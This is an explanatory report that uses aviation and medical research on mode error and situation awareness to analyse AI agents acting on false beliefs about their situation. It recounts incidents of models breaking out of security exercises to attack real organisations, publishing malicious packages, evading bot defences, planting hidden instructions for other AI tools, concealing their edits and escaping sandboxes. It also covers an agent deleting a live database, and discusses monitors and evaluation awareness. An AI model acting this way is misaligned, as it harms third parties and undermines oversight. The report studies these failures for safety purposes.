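# Detecting when an AI agent has lost track of which situation it is really in

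## What does it mean to lose track of the situation?

A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one state of a machine while the machine is in another. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. A viewer presses the "VCR" button and starts a film. Later the phone rings and the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode, where the mute button has no effect. Nothing on the remote shows which mode it is in. People who type a private message into the wrong chat window make the same kind of mistake.

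AI agents can go wrong in a similar way. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. It may handle every step competently and still be wrong about where it is, mistaking a live system for an exercise or a company's working database for a test copy. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied the human version of this failure for decades, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

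### Modes and situation awareness

A mode is one of the ways a system can behave. Problems arise when designers give a device more functions than buttons, so that one button has to do several jobs. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of studies of airline pilots and their automation, describe mode error as carrying out an intention in the way that fits one mode while the device is in another. They call it "inherently a human-machine system breakdown" because it requires both an operator who loses track of the mode and a machine on which the same action has different effects in different modes.

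Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in, and a mode error is an action that follows from that belief. A person can be confused about the mode for an hour without harm, as long as nobody uses a control whose effect depends on it.

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user typed something. Sarter and Woods thought the concept of mode error was too narrow for modern automation, which can run long sequences unaided and change modes without a command. With such a system, the operator's error may be a failure to step in when needed. Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

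Mode awareness is one part of situation awareness, a broader idea that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels. An anaesthetist's work illustrates them:

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts: the patient's oxygen reading has dropped.
- Comprehension is understanding what they mean: the breathing tube has slipped out of place.
- Projection is anticipating what comes next: without a new airway the patient's heart will soon be in danger.

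*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applied this scheme to anonymous reports from hospital staff in Germany. Two experts read each report and judged whether faulty situation awareness had led to the critical action. They concluded that it had in 163 of the 200 cases. Perception failed in 38% of all cases, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12%.

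Those percentages are less reliable than they look. Staff chose what to report, so the figures do not measure how often such errors happen on a ward. When one error led to another, the experts recorded only the most basic one, which inflates the share of perception errors. They also had to infer a stranger's state of mind from a short narrative. In 90% of cases they agreed on whether an awareness error had occurred, but they initially agreed on its level in only about two thirds. It is fairly easy to tell that someone misunderstood the situation but much harder to tell where they went wrong, and this is harder still with AI agents.

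### What an agent can be wrong about

A false premise is an untrue assumption about an agent's circumstances, such as "this network is simulated", that the agent's actions depend on. The agent need not have beliefs in the way a person does. Researchers can test for this dependence by correcting the assumption and checking whether the agent's action changes. If the action stays the same, it did not depend on the assumption, even though the assumption was untrue.

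The best-known cases of 2026 concerned whether the agent's surroundings were real or simulated. In a longer September 2026 assessment of the incidents, Anthropic describes how the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

A more ordinary mistake is to confuse production, the live system that customers use, with a test copy. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor was working in a test copy of software belonging to the company PocketOS when it ran into a credential problem. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a block of cloud storage, which turned out to belong to the live database. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*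 quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test copy. That may be true, but the agent gave this explanation after the event, and a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake whether or not it describes what led to the deletion.

An agent can also be wrong about whose system it is dealing with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, includes a case where a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's.

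What an agent has permission to do is closely tied to ownership. In one of the security tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. So an agent can know that its target is real and still be wrong about what it is authorised to do. Someone who checked only for the words "this is a simulation" would miss this mistake.

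An agent can also overstep without believing anything false. Anthropic's engineering article separates "honest mistakes", in which the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, from "overeager" behaviour, in which it understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. In practice, the two can be hard to distinguish. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes shared copies of code, when the user may have meant only the local ones, that could be either kind of error.

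Even a correct date can mislead a model. A model's training data stop at some point, so the clock may show a time later than anything in them. The State of AI reported that Claude Mythos 5 wrongly took a correct system date of 2026 as proof that its surroundings were staged.

Finally, an agent can lose track of what its earlier actions left behind. Andre and Degani describe a human example from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He then left the highway and let the car slow down on the exit ramp. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

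The problem is worse when someone else performed the earlier actions. One of the doctors in the German reports took over a patient in mid-operation after what he considered a detailed handover. When he replaced an empty infusion bag, the new infusion pushed concentrated adrenaline from the tubing into the patient, whose systolic blood pressure rose to 250. AI agents go through something like a handover when their history grows too long and software replaces it with a summary so that they can keep working, a step engineers call compaction. If the summary omits a fact, the agent no longer has that fact unless it looks it up again. In the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic found abrupt shifts after compactions in how the model answered questions about real-world harm, though that alone does not show which facts the summaries had lost.

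### How the false premise gets there

In some cases the evidence never reaches the agent. Andre and Degani, for example, worked through the possible states of the cruise control one by one and found that the switches looked the same whether the system was merely on or was holding a stored speed in reserve. A driver who understood the system perfectly but had forgotten the last few steps could not have told from the controls what the car would do next. An indicator light would have solved this problem, but more training would not have helped. The equivalent for an AI agent is a prompt that doesn't say which systems it may touch, as in all four incidents that Anthropic examined. In a milder version, the evidence exists but the agent does not fetch it. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had not read the storage provider's documentation before running the deletion.

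In other cases, the agent receives the evidence but misreads it. One of Anthropic's internal research models spent considerable time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. Schulz and colleagues describe a human example, in which an anaesthetist connected a syringe assuming it held the painkiller remifentanil, because a nurse had said the syringe was prepared. It held only saline. The drug's ampoule still lay next to it, a clue the anaesthetist either did not notice or did not connect with the other information. Endsley calls such errors over-reliance on default values, meaning that someone assumes the usual case applies when it does not.

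The remaining cause is that someone tells the agent something false. The prompts in the four Anthropic incidents included the statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Endsley's list of errors, at least as Schulz and colleagues reproduce it, covers data that are missing, hard to make out, unobserved, misperceived or forgotten, but has no separate entry for data that are wrong. One of the German cases comes close. Someone had programmed a pump for the sedative propofol when its syringe held remifentanil, so the display named the wrong drug. The reviewers filed the case under information that was hard to make out, because the lettering was small.

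The omission matters more for agents, because an agent's first picture of its situation comes largely from text that other people wrote. The causes also combine: in the security tests, the false statement came first, and the models then had to interpret everything they found on the real internet in light of it. The wrong briefing explains why the models started with a false premise but not why they kept it despite so much contrary evidence, and a better briefing might not fix that second problem.

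### How far the comparison with pilots holds

The case for applying lessons from cockpits to AI agents is that both can meet the conditions for a mode error. Sarter and Woods require an operator who has lost track and a machine on which the same action has different effects. A command line meets the second condition, since the command that deletes a test database may be identical to the one that deletes the real one. Andre and Degani argue that some designs produce mode errors in any device or field, because the errors depend on the relation between a system's actual state and what the operator can see of it. On that view, the operator does not have to be human.

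But unlike in the cockpit, where a person misunderstands a machine and another machine gives the warning, here the AI agent misunderstands its setting, and a person or another model has to detect the error.

This weakens the comparison in several ways. An autopilot has a limited set of modes, which its designers wrote down, and the aircraft's computers record which one is active. A warning device can read that record or measure the height above the ground directly. No instrument can measure whether an AI agent's situation is real or simulated, or whether a system is the agent's to use or someone else's. The people in charge may not know either, as in the Anthropic tests, where the network's actual configuration contradicted the instructions. A second model that reads the same instructions starts with the same false premise.

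An agent's account of what it believed is also weaker evidence than a pilot's. Sarter and Woods could question pilots in a simulator about what they thought the automation was doing. Pilots misremember, but they have a strong reason to want an accurate picture because their safety depends on it. An agent's false belief may be convenient because it permits the next step of the task. Anthropic first said of the incidents that the models appeared to have believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong because it was based "solely on what Claude said it believed", and concluded that the models' reasoning had favoured the interpretation that let them continue.

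There is also less time to respond. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a warning that a person had to read and think about would have come too late unless something had delayed the action.

The aviation and medical research is therefore a good guide to how a mistaken understanding of a situation forms and what a useful warning looks like, but it is less helpful for deciding where the warning device should get its facts.

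### Monitors and their mistakes

A monitor is a person, program or second model that watches an agent and can raise an alarm or block an action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a second model can examine an agent's riskier actions before they run. This monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade it to approve an action.

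Other monitors read the chain of thought, which this one leaves out. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. It is the most direct place to look for a false premise, since an agent may state it there plainly. But models do not write down everything that influences them, and what they do write can be an argument for something they are already doing.

When the condition a monitor is meant to detect is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When the condition is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct.

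Whether a monitor's alarm is correct depends on exactly what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever an agent writes that its surroundings are simulated. Researchers call such remarks simulation awareness, whether or not they are true. In a genuine exercise they are true, so if the monitor is meant to detect false premises, those alarms are false. Claude Code's monitor is instead meant to stop dangerous actions. When it blocks an agent that knows exactly where it is and is about to do damage, the block is correct even though the agent held no false premise.

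Designers can usually reduce misses by making a monitor flag more actions, but this also produces more false alarms. Claude Code's monitor handles this tradeoff in two steps. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, looks at each action first, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged. The slower check removes most of the false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the filter had flagged.

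The number of false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs among all the cases a monitor examines. The base rate is very low for the worst failures. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work, deliberately including many kinds of task, and found the four incidents it already knew about but no others as serious. When a condition is that rare, a monitor that misclassifies only a tiny share of harmless cases can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

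## What have AI agents done on a false picture of where they were?

The best-documented cases come from capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models went outside such an exercise and attacked real organisations. The same outside company had built all four exercises, and in each one Anthropic wrongly told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic ran the tests without the filters that normally stop Claude from hacking, as is usual for this kind of work. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

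In fairness to the models, a target that looks real is weak evidence that it is real in this setting. Designers of such exercises add realistic details on purpose, as Anthropic pointed out in July, and the agent's job is to attack. But the models came across much more than realistic details.

### Mythos 5 publishes a package

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a made-up company, which it correctly recognised as made up. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. In its written reasoning, it kept treating whatever it reached as part of the simulation.

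Mythos 5 took its plan from a document inside the exercise, which told the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. If the model published malicious code under that name, the company's computers would presumably install it. When it tried to sign up, it ran into PyPI's defences against bots and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and therefore unacceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because of the 2026 date and partly because the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, came from authorities it did not recognise.

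Mythos 5 spent most of the run getting the package published. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers required a phone number. Phone numbers cost money, so Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. At one point it speculated that the simulation's payment processor might have a button for faking a payment. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

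PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 took the systems for scripted actors in the exercise. One company's scanner leaked login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

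Even in its first, more forgiving account, Anthropic thought a human tester who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised this was no longer just an exercise.

### A research model tests the internet

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, did investigate whether the internet it had reached was real. The exercise software shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours, in the middle of the task. While searching for the missing machine, the model came upon the public internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) working this out.

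The model gathered mixed evidence. One security certificate exactly matched the published fingerprint of the genuine one. But a reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real round trip over its connection, and a well-known public file store seemed to be missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, dated in the future.

The model then scanned about 9,000 addresses, according to Anthropic. When it found live machines close to its old target, it assumed they were targets for other competitors in the exercise, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

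Anthropic initially took this as an encouraging sign. It has since re-run the model many times from the same point in the recorded transcript, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Small chances can add up over a long run, so the model might have stopped eventually, but nobody could have relied on it to stop by any particular point.

### Opus 4.7 finds a company with the right name

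Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It noted that the company's website was real. Later it counted 433 accounts, described them as belonging to real users, and started working out which name was the one it needed.

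The model downloaded the users' email addresses, read private data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. In three other runs of the same exercise, the model attacked the same company. Anthropic found that in all four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

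During the attack, Opus 4.7 came across user accounts such as "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" is the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. If so, one agent's mistake may have misled another, since a model that already assumed the company was part of the exercise could easily have taken the accounts as confirmation.

### Opus 4.6 tries to give up

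The oldest incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. During an exercise, the model accidentally made its target machine unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. The model correctly identified the task as impossible and issued the command for abandoning it, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times.

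In between, it looked for other ways to the target and found a route to the internet. It reached a stranger's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator control. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information before it used up its token allowance.

This model never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages, it treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in 1% it considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise. In one of the latter, it wrote that they could be "random cloud instances".

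In at least three of these incidents, the trouble began after the intended route had failed. (Mythos 5 may be an exception, since Anthropic is unsure whether the PyPI plan was the solution the designers had in mind.) An agent that can neither finish nor quit has a strong reason to decide that the next machine it finds is a legitimate target. One experiment suggests that this matters a great deal. When Anthropic re-ran the internal research model with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model quit every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

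### The maintainer whom Mythos 5 called a persona

In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt contained a false statement that could have misled the models. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, nobody told the agents that they had no internet access. AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of those runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run.

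In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that fitted the theme of its exercise. It picked one and tried to slip malicious code into it. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, later asked the model in reconstructions of the incident why it thought the maintainer was not real. Most often it cited a file in the project called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 treated this file as bait planted by an exercise designer. Many human programmers keep such a file, so its presence was not evidence of whether the maintainer was real.

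The model submitted the malicious code as a proposed change and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

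AISI made a different mistake in the prompt, a misconfiguration that led the agent in a number of runs to think the exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error can't fully explain the misbehavior. A false statement about internet access isn't necessary for this kind of failure either, since Mythos 5 arrived at much the same premise without one.

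Compaction may have helped the premise survive. When Järviniemi and colleagues put the transcript through the standard compaction process, the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. An agent that resumed work from such a summary would find its earlier guess recorded as fact. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones before running their experiments, and Mythos 5 still continued the attack, so the wording cannot have been the only reason it did so.

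Mythos 5 may or may not have believed what it wrote about the maintainer, but the immediate difficulty for a monitor is that an agent can write such things about anybody.

### A deletion in ordinary work

Agent tasks rarely start with an instruction to hack something. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 happened during routine programming, and no one has reported that the agent had an opponent, a flag to capture or a false briefing.

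The agent knew it was working in a test copy of the company's software. It deleted a block of cloud storage, assuming this would affect only that copy, but the deletion wiped the live database.

The PocketOS case resembles the Mythos 5 case. Both agents were right at first about where they were, since Mythos 5's exercise was a simulation and the PocketOS agent was in a test copy. Both kept the same idea of where they were after their actions had begun to reach outside those environments.

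However, a monitor would have had many more chances to intervene with Mythos 5 than at PocketOS. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions before publishing the package, and a person reading along could have stopped it at almost any point. At PocketOS, a single command did the damage. The PocketOS case is also less well documented, and nobody has published reruns of the kind Anthropic and AISI carried out.

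### How often models do this

AISI's exercise provides a rough rate from a real test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

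Both organisations used simulations to get larger numbers. Anthropic built a capture-the-flag exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. It ran on a fake internet that another AI model improvised during the test. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model took at least one of several actions, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one such action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

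Anthropic also tried tasks outside security, such as general software engineering and machine learning. The model could not complete them without probing or escaping its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was working in.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI used an automated pipeline to produce 100 simulated scenarios, each with a specified target that was in scope. The agent began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, much as it would after a compaction. The researchers measured how far it went towards attacking outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source software. The final stage was trying to deliver malicious code. Every model they tested frequently investigated a third party, but most rarely reached that stage.

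| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in Anthropic's coding tasks | Attempted delivery of malicious code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
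| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Mythos 5 behaved worst in both studies of security exercises, by a wide margin. The absolute rates are much less reliable than this ranking. Opus 5 caused severe harm in nearly a third of Anthropic's runs but attempted delivery in only 1% of AISI's. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted, since Anthropic counted even a fake account as severe harm. Anthropic's exercise also differed in having no legitimate solution and in using a model to play the environment that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use.

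Some of the low figures may make the models look more restrained than they are. When GPT-5.5 held back in AISI's scenarios, it reasoned mostly about practical obstacles to the attack and less about whether the attack was harmful or out of scope. Its 0% may therefore reflect the attack's difficulty more than the model's restraint. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, and it might have gone further with more room.

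A deeper problem with both studies is that the agents were right that something was fake. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Everything in the exercise was fake, so its only mistake was taking the infrastructure for real. The same problem applies to GPT-6 Astra's 32% in AISI's scenarios, because that model wrote in 89% of its runs that its command results were fabricated.

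So the simulations measure how readily a model does harm once it has concluded that nothing is real. They are less informative about how often it reaches that conclusion wrongly. Järviniemi and colleagues cite more direct evidence from real work, an OpenAI report that found simulation awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. That is a small percentage of a very large amount of work. But the figure counts remarks and doesn't show how many led to a harmful action.

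AISI still advises testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. This seems right, because Mythos 5 described its surroundings that way while it was on the real internet.

### Why the newer Claude models do better

In Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5, but somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. On that test, Mythos 5 looks unusually bad, and its successors look like a return to normal. The sandbox tasks show a clearer improvement over the whole series.

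Anthropic's preferred explanation is better training. It has removed or repaired many practice tasks that models could complete by cheating, and added deliberately impossible tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure. Mythos 5 had little training on these. Anthropic trained two versions of it, one with early examples of such tasks and one without. The version without them was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found this version much more usable, and its results on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

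An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further on a broader set of these tasks. It then scored the models for biased reasoning, meaning a tendency to read evidence in whatever way permits what the model is already doing. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the midway copy averaged 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that the training changes how a model reasons in tests, although Anthropic has not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

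Järviniemi and colleagues raise another possibility, that the newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested. Evaluation awareness, which means that a model states or suspects that it is being tested, can have the opposite effect to simulation awareness. An agent that thinks a website is fake may be willing to attack it, but if it also suspects that researchers built the site to see whether it would attack, it has a reason to hold back.

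In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it reliably behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models did so much more often, so AISI could not say with confidence whether they had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Anthropic's training experiment does not settle this either, because it also measured behaviour in simulations, and the scores could have fallen because training made the model more alert to tests.

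Two further results suggest that training is at least part of the explanation. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their surroundings were simulated, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude it. If the newer models had only become better at spotting artificial environments, we would expect them to have called this one simulated more often.

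Anthropic also replayed the real incidents, placing different models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package and looking at what each did next. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. The transcript came from the real internet, so it contained none of the clumsy details that can give a simulation away. But a model might still suspect a test when it reads a real transcript, and its behavior at a single step is weak evidence of how it would behave over a thousand.

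Opus 5 was an exception in the replays, as it almost never held back at the point where the internal research model had begun to engage its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 held back there about three quarters of the time. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which reports on the model's testing, also records that Opus 5 still sometimes reasons in a biased way.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that makes the models or from the institute whose exercise went wrong. Both have arranged for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's agreement covers all four of its incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The transcripts could help resolve the dispute over the newer models by showing how those models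 behave during ordinary work, when they have less reason to suspect a test.

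## How do pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

An airliner's autopilot follows targets that the pilots set, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. Its mode determines which target it follows and how. In heading select mode, the aircraft turns to a compass direction the pilot has set. In vertical speed mode, it climbs or descends at a fixed number of feet per minute. Turning, climbing and engine thrust each have their own modes, so several are active at once.

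Pilots choose modes and targets in two places. They make immediate changes with knobs and buttons on a panel just below the windscreen, and type a plan for the whole route into the flight management system, a computer that can steer the aircraft from one target to the next without further instructions. The system's vertical navigation mode, VNAV, calculates when to start descending and how steeply. Short text labels on each pilot's main display show which modes are active.

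### Why there are so many modes

A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). One reason there are so many is that pilots want different amounts of automation at different times. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude on the Boeing 737-300. When they asked pilots in a simulator to climb to 5,000 feet after take-off, most used the panel, which is quick and lets them keep their heads up. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots typed the change into the computer because they felt they had time.

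Some mode changes protect the aircraft. If a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for too steep a climb, the 737's software switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe.

Other complexity comes from how engineers built the equipment. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* (Butler, Miller and colleagues) cites Tony Lambregts, a specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration, who traced much of it to engineers designing the autopilot and the automatic throttle separately. When Boeing engineers designed a guidance system from scratch, they needed only seven modes.

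### How a crew loses track

The simplest cause is a control that does different things in different modes. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe) describes an example involving the altitude knob. A pilot dials in a new altitude and the aircraft starts to climb. As it gets close, the autopilot switches to a capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. While the autopilot is in this mode, air traffic control asks for a lower altitude, which the aircraft has already passed. The pilot turns the same knob, but the autopilot responds differently in capture mode, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off.

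Pilots can also lose track when the mode changes without anyone commanding it, as it did in that example. In December 2007 a 737 captain reported flying through the wake of another aircraft during a turn. The turbulence knocked the autopilot out of heading select mode, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft had strayed about 70 degrees from its intended course before air traffic control corrected it. In another report that Rosenkrans reproduces, a first officer accidentally put the autopilot into climb mode while cleaning the control panel with a wet wipe.

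Designers can search for uncommanded mode changes before an aircraft flies. Butler and colleagues wrote the mode rules of a simplified guidance system for a business jet as a mathematical model. They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to try to prove that the system had no indirect mode changes, meaning changes that happen without crew input. The proof failed, and the exceptions could be read from the steps that failed. In one, flying too fast switched on the guidance cues on the pilots' display and activated two new modes. This method finds changes that could surprise a pilot, but it can't show which ones will.

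The remaining trap is weak feedback. The mode labels are small, and pilots may have to check several displays and pages of the computer to interpret them. A green box appears briefly around a label when the mode changes, but pilots miss 30 to 40% of these changes, according to the Boeing researchers.

Woods and Sarter (1998) argue in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that the danger is greatest when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the crew doesn't fully understand how it works, and the feedback is weak. Crews generally discover the misunderstanding from what the aircraft does rather than from the displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time left to recover.

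### What Sarter and Woods found

The researcher Earl Wiener found that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 were still surprised by its automation. Sarter and Woods later began their own research by asking 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline to describe specific times its automation had surprised them. Only 135 replied to the questionnaire, about 15%, and pilots with a surprise to describe may have been more likely to respond. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how common they are.

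VNAV accounted for 63 of the reported problems, more than any other feature. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In one VNAV case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the computer did not start it, and the airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, and the aircraft sped up to its maximum permitted speed.

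The researchers also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews mastered the basics quickly, but even in their last sessions they had trouble with unusual situations. For instance, many could describe what the automation did in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an abandoned one.

For the simulator study, Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots, 14 of them experienced on the 737-300 and six just finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems they had already identified, and asked the pilots during it what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

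Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still pushing the levers forward, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or the levers may advance again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection, and one of the four who gave the right answer immediately didn't know why it was necessary.

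Later in the flight, the researchers asked the pilots how they would leave approach mode if air traffic control suddenly wanted them to turn away. Seven of the 20 did not know how. Near the end, the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice that its symbols had vanished from the display, even though they were looking directly at it.

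Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six new pilots forgot at least once to activate the mode that would use a target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards.

Some of these results depend on what pilots said they would do, and a pilot who forgets the automatic throttle in an interview might still feel the levers move and hold them back. The sample was also a small group of volunteers. Still, the same kinds of problem appeared in the survey, the training sessions and the simulator.

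In a later, larger study, Mauro and colleagues asked airline pilots to explain five surprises like the altitude-capture case, and analysed 178 questionnaires. When the aircraft overshot a turn onto its approach, much as it might under a human pilot, 83% gave only acceptable explanations. Only 49% did so for the altitude-capture case, and 21% for a descent in which VNAV missed its altitude limits. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who did well. Ordinary flying does not seem to teach pilots how these modes work, presumably because they seldom find out why something went wrong.

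These problems also occur on real flights. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US group of airlines, manufacturers and government agencies, collected 480 incident and accident reports and studied 50 in detail for its *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008). In nearly all 50, the crew had misunderstood what the automation was doing or could not work out how to use it to correct the problem. Crews who switched to a different level of automation often made things worse. The team had picked the 50 because they involved such problems, so they don't show how often the problems arise.

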